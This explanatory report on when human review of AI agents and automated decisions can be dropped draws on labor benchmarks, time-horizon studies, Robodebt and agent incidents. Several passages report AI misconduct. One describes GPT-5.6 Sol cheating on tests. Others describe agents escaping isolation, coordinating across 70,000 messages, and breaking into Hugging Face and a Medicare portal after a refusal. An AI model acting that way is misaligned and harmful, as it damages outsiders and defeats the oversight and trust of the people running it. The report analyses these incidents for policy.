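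The agent gets the brief and the files and works without asking questions. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's, taking 11.4 minutes each on average, and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because almost all the agents' work failed when the study began. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always on a rejection. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

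### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The table shows later results from Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the approximate number of projects each rate represents.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
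| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Many news reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects corresponds to 35 passes. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which is consistent with three more passes among the other 22 projects.

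With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably not due to chance, but the early rankings depended on one or two projects.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. But Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored below 4%, while the three models tested in July under similar conditions scored between 6.3% and 15.8%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, so today's best agents probably do better than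 the leaderboard shows.

### Which projects succeed

In the October 2025 tests, agents did best at audio work, such as separating a singer's voice from the music, and at making logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. Common failures were poor quality (46% of the agents' deliverables), missing parts (36%) and damaged files (18%). One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

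Newer agents make subtler mistakes. One brief asked for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the small claws holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce the attractive bathroom picture it delivered, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was unfinished. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

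The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that agents were no more likely to fail on the longer ones. Current agents may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, but a model can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Across other benchmarks, too, longer tasks don't consistently have lower scores. Brand and Burnham compared the top scores in February 2026 on three sets of tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly written office work, tasks took people about seven hours and the best model matched or beat the professional 74% of the time. On APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, tasks took about two hours and the best score was 30%. On the Remote Labor Index, tasks took 29 hours and the best score was 4%. The scores are only roughly comparable, because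 the tests are judged differently and the APEX-Agents tasks were designed to be hard for models. Still, the type of work seems to matter more than how long it takes.

### How long projects score on the five conditions

| Condition | Freelance project | Open research question |
|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Not met | Not met |
| High volume | Partly met | Not met |
| Small bounded loss | Partly met | Not met |
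| Fast outcome feedback | Partly met | Not met |
| Standardized inputs | Not met | Not met |

Upwork handles many projects, but few are closely alike, so an agent's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the next. The stakes vary too, with the largest projects in the index costing over $10,000. A client who dislikes a logo will say so the same day, but a wrong measurement on a floor plan may go unnoticed until a builder uses it.

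Research meets the conditions for full automation less well than freelance projects do, because each question is new and there may be no agreed sign of success. Other researchers may build for months on a wrong finding that looks right, so nobody can put an upper limit on the loss.

### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing n steps is 0.98ⁿ. For 20 steps that is 67%, and for 100 steps it is 13%. To succeed at a 20-step task nine times in ten, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

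Signal65, a commercial testing firm, also found that a model that completed 98.6% of single office jobs finished only about 90% of five-job sequences in IT work, the hardest category. If each job had an independent 98.6% chance of success, the model would finish 93% of sequences. The need to look up information explains some of the remaining gap. Across five kinds of work, Fable 5.1 failed 7% of sequences, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed 14%.

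Mistakes are not always independent. An agent may get a whole project wrong because it misread the brief, yet do other projects well. When mistakes cluster like this, they fall on fewer tasks, so more than 67% of 20-step tasks succeed at the same average error rate.

Correcting mistakes makes a bigger difference. Let e be the chance of a mistake at a step, r the share of mistakes that the agent notices and fixes, and g the share of correct steps that it spoils by "fixing" them. The chance that a step ends up right is then

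1 − e(1 − r) − (1 − e)g

An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of its steps completes 67% of 20-step tasks if it never checks its work. If it checks and fixes 80% of its mistakes without spoiling any correct steps, it completes 92%. That drops to 84% if it also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps. If it spoils 2% of them, it completes only 62%, which is worse than not checking.

Agents can also check their work at intervals. Suppose the agent tests its work after every five steps and, if the test fails, redoes those steps once. Each block succeeds on the first attempt 90% of the time and within two attempts 99% of the time, so all four blocks succeed 96% of the time. This adds about 10% to the work. But it requires a test that reliably detects failure and a second attempt that doesn't repeat the first mistake.

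Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that could not check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design. Judging work in these fields means opening it in the right program and looking at it or trying it out. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent, a critic, which inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center found that the critic helped, because agents working alone tend to overrate their work, but it didn't publish by how much.

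### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR, which also ran the study of maintainers' opinions on agents' code, first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in its set. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

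chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon), and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human time, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish such a task in far less than 16 hours.

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses. Solving the equation for 80% gives a horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If h is 16 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the agent's 80% horizon is 4 hours. If β is 0.5, success falls off more gradually and the 80% horizon is only 1 hour. With β at 1, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes, although a curve fitted mostly to harder tasks doesn't predict such high success rates well. So an agent that can do two days' work half the time may be fit to do only very short tasks without review.

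Recent horizon estimates are uncertain, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on its tracker. A horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half. Estimating it requires tasks that the agent often fails, but the best agents now pass most of the ones METR has. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR switched to a new set in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, even though the models had not changed (METR, 2026).

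The same proportional increase in the horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

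An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. If the scoring software counts a cheated task as a success, the result overestimates the agent's horizon.

Another dispute is whether horizons reveal much about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than METR's tests suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, which are more clear-cut than most work. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents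 improve, which would slow the growth of a horizon measured on those tasks.

In November 2026, METR responded to the criticism that its tasks were too tidy by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

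### Agents on open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail both about one time in twenty. The judges had written the original papers, so they knew the questions better than anyone but may have preferred their own approach. The study does show that an agent can finish the part of research that resembles programming and still produce something an expert won't accept.

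*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express summarises more optimistic findings from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, though these were informal polls and interviews. Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and people still controlled the work. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

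The two findings are compatible. A researcher who gives an agent a small piece of work can check the result, discard it if it is wrong and try again within the hour. No one corrects an agent this way when it works through the whole question alone.

### An agent that ran a shop

Running a business is also a long task, but it consists of many small decisions, and sales records quickly show whether they make money. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

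The shop lost money. The agent gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and at one point told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Each loss was small, but the agent did not reliably learn from them. It agreed that employee discounts made little sense when nearly all its customers were employees, but resumed them within days.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. A second AI agent acted as chief executive, but it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed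 testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers might have caused less trouble.

Much of the improvement probably came from the required checks, which worked like the fixed rules in the refund example. Fast feedback on sales had been available from the start but had not been enough by itself.

### How much work agents could take over

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) try to answer this question for the world economy with an Agent Delegability Index. They took 18,796 descriptions of work tasks from a US government database and had AI models rate how much of each task an agent could do. They then weighted the tasks by how many people do each job in 146 countries.

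They found that agents could at least partly take over 35.2% of task time, and could fully take over 2.5%. (The first score on the Remote Labor Index was also 2.5%, by coincidence.) In partial delegation, a person still has to do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work. Even in full delegation, a person assigns the task and accepts the result, so the 2.5% does not measure how much work could go without review. Agents could at least partly take over 48.7% of task time in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people do physical work.

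Full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of a conversation or a physical job, and long ones usually include a step that needs a person. The chance of needing a person grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of an error does. If each step has a 5% chance of needing a person, a 20-step task has only a 36% chance of needing nobody.

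These numbers depend heavily on the models that produced them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated every task from its written description, and no agent attempted any of them. Sonnet's ratings alone put the at-least-partly delegable share at 35.3%, and Haiku's put it at 51.4%. The final figure is close to Sonnet's because the researchers used the lower rating whenever the models disagreed. The 12-minute peak also depends on the models' estimates of how long each task takes.

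People rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and their ratings matched the models' exactly 71% of the time. One of the paper's authors led this group. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so we can't tell how often people would disagree with each other. The index is better evidence of which kinds of work are hard to delegate than of exact percentages.

### Is verification cost another condition?

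Verification cost is the time or money needed to find out whether a piece of work is right. Suppose a firm has an agent try a task, checks the result and pays a professional if the agent failed. Let A be the cost of the agent, V the cost of checking, H the price of the professional, and s the agent's chance of success. The firm expects to pay A + V + (1 − s)H, so trying the agent first saves money when

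A + V < s × H

On the Remote Labor Index, an evaluator took 11.4 minutes to judge work that had taken a professional 28.9 hours on average. With Fable 5's 15.8% success rate and an average project price of $633, trying the agent first saves money on average if the agent and the check together cost less than $100. That limit may be too high. The six projects Manus completed in 2025 were worth $287 on average, so agents may succeed mostly on cheaper work. At that price, the limit for Fable 5 would be about $45, while its budget was up to $150 a project.

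A real client would also take longer to check the agent's work than the evaluators, who could compare it with a finished professional version. In research, no such version exists, and an expert may have to repeat much of the work to check it. If checking costs 60% as much as doing the job, an agent has to succeed more than 60% of the time to save money, even if running it is free.

When checking an agent's work is expensive, firms can be pushed towards skipping the check. Suppose an agent's research results are wrong half the time, a wrong result costs $4,000, and a check costs $3,000 and catches 80% of errors. Each check prevents an expected $1,600 in losses, which is less than it costs, so the review rule from the start of this report favours dropping it. But each unchecked result then carries an expected loss of $2,000. The rule only compares reviewing the agent's work with not reviewing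 it, so it leaves out the option of not using the agent at all.

If a person can easily check an agent's work, that is a reason to keep the reviewer, so the case for full automation is stronger when software can do the checking, as tests do for code. Software checks also help developers train better models. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task it practises, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can confirm the answer.

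Software can't yet check freelance projects well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The center adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
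| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed were substandard. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress, but a client could not rely on it to decide which work to accept. Agents that are bad at operating design software are also bad at using it to inspect someone else's design.

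Lending is the main reason not to treat easy verification as a strict requirement for full automation. Car lenders can't check in advance whether a borrower will repay, so they rely on the results of past loans. Easy verification therefore substitutes for a good record of past outcomes, and it matters most for one-off projects, which have no such record.

### Whether better models solve the problem

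If an agent never corrects its mistakes, its chance of success falls to half after about 0.69 / e steps, where e is the chance of a mistake at each step. That is 34 steps at a 2% error rate and 69 at 1%. For a 90% chance of success, the limits are about 5 and 10 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a firm can delegate, but the agent still becomes unreliable on long enough tasks.

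Correcting mistakes along the way can remove that limit. If a reliable test follows each block of steps and the agent can keep retrying, a longer task takes more work but need not fail more often. Better models help here if they notice more of their mistakes as well as make fewer. Without a reliable test, retrying doesn't help, because the agent can't tell which attempt was right.

Better agents also make human checking look less worthwhile. When 84% of results are unacceptable, as with Fable 5, an evaluator who takes 11.4 minutes per result finds a bad one about every 14 minutes. If only 5% were unacceptable, finding each one would take nearly four hours. The remaining errors would probably also be harder to see, as with GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom. Firms may give better agents larger projects, which take longer to check.

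The evidence so far doesn't settle how much of this better models will overcome. METR's results suggest that progress has been slower on tasks that need judgment. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work that no program can reliably score, rose about sixfold in nine months, so improvement is not limited to tasks with automatic checks.

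## Robodebt and the 2026 agent break-ins: losses that fell on outsiders

A client who dislikes an agent's logo can refuse to pay for it, so the loss falls on whoever ran the agent. Other mistakes harm people who had no say in the automation. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government agency billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts calculated with a faulty formula, in a scheme known as Robodebt. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Whether these cases meet the condition of small, bounded loss depends on whether one counts everyone's losses or only those of the organisation that automated the decision.

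### Splitting the loss

The loss L in the review rule has two parts, the decider's own loss, K, and the external loss, X, so L = K + X. A firm that looks only at its own accounts drops review when

p × d × K < c + w

Dropping review costs society more than it saves when

p × d × (K + X) > c + w

A company can gain by dropping human review even when its customers lose more than it gains. Suppose a payments company's software freezes accounts that it suspects of fraud, and 5% of the freezes are wrong. A reviewer would catch 60% of the mistakes and cost $20 a case in time and delay. A wrongful freeze costs the company $200 in lost business and costs the customer $1,800 in missed rent, penalty fees and wasted time. Review saves the company 0.05 × 0.6 × $200, or $6 a case, so the company gains $14 a case by dropping it. But review also saves customers $54 a case. Over 100,000 cases without review,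 the company gains $1.4 million and its customers lose $5.4 million.

Better software doesn't necessarily remove this conflict. With these numbers, the company gains from dropping review once the error rate falls below 16.7%, but the company and its customers together gain only once it falls below 1.7%. The company's threshold is ten times as high because it bears only a tenth of the total loss. Software that improves from a 20% error rate to 1% passes through the whole range between these thresholds, where dropping review benefits the company but causes a net loss overall.

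When the decider bears most of the loss, as Knight Capital did, K is close to L and the two thresholds are nearly equal.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The agency that pays them, now called Services Australia, also holds annual income figures from the tax office. Services Australia says that when it found an unexplained difference between those figures and what a recipient had reported, it calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's figure across fortnights. This method treated the person as having earned the same amount every fortnight. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11.

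An example with invented payment rules shows what goes wrong. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives the full $500 payment in each. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, reports it and stops claiming. Under the rules, the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she owes nothing.

Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If she had earned that much in each fortnight she claimed, her payment would have been $450 lower each time. Averaging therefore produces a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, which is 90% of what she received.

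Income averaging is accurate for people whose pay is steady all year. An expert who advised the official inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. This is especially true of students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Robodebt's inputs were highly standardized, since every tax record gave an income figure in the same format. But the law required the fortnightly pattern of income, and neither more careful software nor a person could work that out from an annual total, so someone had to get the payslips.

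### Who had to prove the debt

Getting the payslips used to be part of the agency's work. According to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff previously reviewed a case by hand when there was a mismatch in income. Under Robodebt, a mismatch that the recipient did not explain could become a debt. From September 2016, an online platform asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. The agency also used debt collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

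Recipients who wanted to disprove a debt often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the agency had the power to demand those documents itself. The scheme effectively reversed the burden of proof, so a person could owe money because they had lost a payslip.

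Some Robodebt debts were not fully automated decisions. The agency called the first stage, a 2015 pilot, the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the tax that employers withhold from wages), so staff probably still handled cases then. But a person who applies the same formula to the same annual figure can't catch the formula's errors. In the review rule, such a person costs c and has a d close to zero.

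Each error cost the agency very little. If a recipient proved that the debt was wrong, the agency dropped it and lost some staff time. If the recipient could not, or gave up, the agency collected the money. Suppose a false debt is $4,000, 30% of recipients get it cancelled, and each cancellation costs the agency $200 in staff time. The agency's own loss per error is then

K = 0.3 × $200 − 0.7 × $4,000 = −$2,740

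K is negative because the average error brings money in, so an agency that considered only its own budget would not have paid anything for review. A public agency doesn't keep such money as profit, but the government introduced the scheme to improve its budget.

The agency also had feedback, but even fast feedback protects outsiders only if the decision-maker has a reason to act on it. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the tribunal that heard welfare appeals struck down the use of averaging in many decisions, and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. The scheme continued until November 2019. Zillow closed its house-buying business within months of overpaying for houses, because the losses were its own.

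### What Robodebt cost, and who paid

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported on 7 July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and a costly failure in both human and economic terms. In the report's preface, reprinted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission criticised the rushed launch and how little interest there was in whether the scheme was lawful.

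Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people, or an average of up to A$4,300 each. In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims, which probably counts people more broadly. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. No sum in the review rule can properly represent that loss, and a rule that counts only the agency's budget leaves it out.

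The government reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020. According to a timeline from The Conversation, it agreed that November to repay the A$751 million it had collected, plus A$112 million in interest. After the Commission's findings, the recipients' lawyers appealed against that settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

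The repayment only returned money that the agency should never have taken. The two later sums total A$587 million, or at most about A$1,500 for each person the scheme pursued. The state eventually bore much of the measurable loss, but the last settlement came almost ten years after the online platform opened, and a different government agreed to it. An expense that far in the future has little influence on the people deciding whether to keep human review.

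### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models ran with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

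OpenAI let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 agents took part in the attack.

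That is more than half of the agents, and they did not act independently, since they exchanged over 70,000 messages. Knight Capital's servers made the same mistake because they shared a defect. Agents that communicate can also recruit one another, so a firm can't estimate the chance of 700 failures from the chance of one.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym, while METR's investigation concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked. On either account, they attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of the test, and nobody had asked them to. A score that rewards solving the problem but deducts nothing for damage to other people's computers leaves out losses to outsiders, as a firm's accounts do.

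Hugging Face then had to investigate a break-in that came from another company's test. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, outside forensic specialists helped, and OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on other services. OpenAI itself also had to repair its research systems, bring in the security firm CrowdStrike and pause some of its training.

### The Medicare portal

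An OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government system in June, though no one outside the company knew. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. After it was refused some data, it entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that had run Robodebt.

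The files contained totals and no personal information, according to the reports Infobae cites, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The burden on Australia was mostly the work of finding out what had happened, including an urgent review by several government agencies.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released on 23 November. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. Someone at OpenAI had noted it by 12 August, 54 days later, and OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days after that. The email went to a general inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day.

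The agents entered at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this change let the company report another intrusion, involving the state of New South Wales, within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

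On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider such a rule and set no start date. The duty is therefore intended but not yet law.

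According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government also plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, and its new AI standards should reach parliament in 2027. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

### Why network access has no natural cap

Restrictions on what the software can do limit the loss from many automated decisions. A shop can cap each refund at the price of the order, and an order to buy 100 shares at no more than $40 can't cost over $4,000, however badly the software judges the case. Losses can still add up across many orders, as they did at Knight, but the firm can state the most that one correctly placed order can lose.

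An agent with open access to networks has no such figure. Each computer system j that it could reach has some chance, rⱼ, that the agent will break in during a task, and some harm, hⱼ, if it does. The expected external loss from one task is then approximately

X per task = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + r₃h₃ + …

The sum covers every system the agent can reach, and most of them have nothing to do with the task. Looking up medicine spending is worth the same to the user whether the agent can reach one government portal or a thousand hospitals. But the worst outcome depends on what other organisations keep on their computers, which neither the user nor the developer knows.

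More capable agents can make this worse. Better software normally makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p. But an agent that is better at using computers can also get into systems with stronger defences, which probably hold more valuable things, so the maximum loss can rise while p falls.

Even very rare break-ins can outweigh the value of ordinary tasks. If an agent does research tasks worth $20 each, and one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in that costs somebody else $2 million, the expected external loss is $20 a task, which cancels the entire benefit. A developer would struggle to detect a rate that low. By the 3/n formula from the customer service example, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

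A developer can restore a cap on losses by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent with no outside connection can damage only the machines it runs on, and one that can open ten approved websites also puts those ten at risk. The cap holds only while these limits work. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its controls failed.

Another option is to bring in a person only when an agent runs into a refusal, as the Medicare agent did before it entered the portal. If software outside the agent sent every refusal to a person, one task in 50 ran into one, and each check cost $2, the average task would cost four cents more. This would catch only break-ins that follow a visible refusal, but it would cost far less than reviewing every step.

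The table scores both kinds of decision on the five conditions, with the loss condition split in two.

| Condition | Robodebt notice | Agent task with open network access |
|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Not met | Not met |
| High volume | Met | Partly met |
| Small bounded loss, to the decider | Met | Partly met |
| Small bounded loss, to outsiders | Not met | Not met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Partly met | Partly met |
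| Standardized inputs | Met | Not met |

If only the agency's losses count, Robodebt meets three conditions fully and one partly, a better score than automated car lending, which has lasted for years. Someone applying the conditions would have identified the scheme as dangerous only by also counting the recipients' losses.

### Making the decider pay

The simplest remedy is liability, where the law makes the decider compensate the people it harms. X then becomes part of the decider's own loss, so the decider has a reason to keep review where society needs it. If the payments company had to repay customers for wrongful freezes, review would save it $60 a case and cost $20, so it would keep the reviewer. The Air Canada tribunal did this on a small scale when it made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer.

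Liability works fully only if injured people find out what happened, can prove who did it, and win. Let q be the chance of all three. The decider then counts only q × X, so it keeps review when

p × d × (K + q × X) > c + w

For the payments company, q has to be above about 26%. A customer whose account is frozen knows which company froze it, so q may be high enough. But many Robodebt recipients could not have known that the formula behind their debt was unlawful. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

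A developer that expects to pay damages for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer. A legal duty to report, with penalties for not reporting, offsets this. OpenAI has told Australia that it would support such a framework. But a developer must first notice what its agents did, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare break-in.

Compensation can also come too late, or be impossible. Robodebt's recipients waited years for it, and a settlement can't compensate anyone for a death.

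### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even perfect enforcement can't make a firm pay more than it owns. A party that can't pay the damages a court would award against it is called "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such parties have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up risky activities, because they would pay for only part of the harm they cause.

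Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets runs agents with open network access, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that they cause $500 million of harm. A safeguard that removes the risk for $50,000 a year would prevent an expected $500,000 of harm a year. But the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it saves an expected $45,000 a year by going without the safeguard. The start-up would buy it only if it had at least $50 million to lose.

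This problem also applies to large developers. They have far more to lose, but their agents can also reach far more systems, and a large firm can leave the riskiest work to a small one. Fines have the same limit as damages, because both come out of the firm's assets.

Criminal law might get around the limit if it could punish individuals. The Australian review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that didn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. As described, the offence applies to the company, which can't be imprisoned. Punishing directors would give the start-up's managers a reason to buy the safeguard, however little money the company had. It could also make them too cautious about useful work, and prosecutors would have to show which steps were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

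### What insurance can add

An insurer can pay for harm when the firm can't. If the start-up had to carry $500 million of insurance, a fair premium would be about $500,000 a year without the safeguard and close to nothing with it. Buying the safeguard would then save the start-up about $450,000 a year, which would give it an incentive that its own assets are too small to provide.

The start-up would not buy this insurance unless the law required it, because it would pay $500,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $5,000, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Many countries require drivers to have insurance for the same reason.

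The insurer also has to know how likely the harm is and whether the firm has the safeguard. Car insurers can estimate the likelihood of harm from millions of past accidents, but there have been only a handful of agent break-ins, and the models involved go out of use within a year or so. If an insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge both the same premium, and firms lose the incentive to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could then make matters worse, because the firm no longer risks even its own $5 million.

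The claims may also come all at once, while an insurer relies on few of its customers having an accident in the same year. If 1,000 customers run agents on the same model, and the correlation between their losses is only 0.01, the formula from the stock trading example shows that they spread the risk only as well as about 91 independent customers would. Insurers can cap what they pay, but that again leaves the largest losses with outsiders. Narrow uses are easier to insure. The maker of the software that reads eye photographs can insure its promise to clinics partly because the approved label fixes what the software may do.

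### Audits, and who controls them

An audit can find a fault before anyone sues. In an afternoon, a Robodebt auditor could have compared the fortnightly earnings on a few recipients' payslips with the averaged figures. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could check them. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such decisions.

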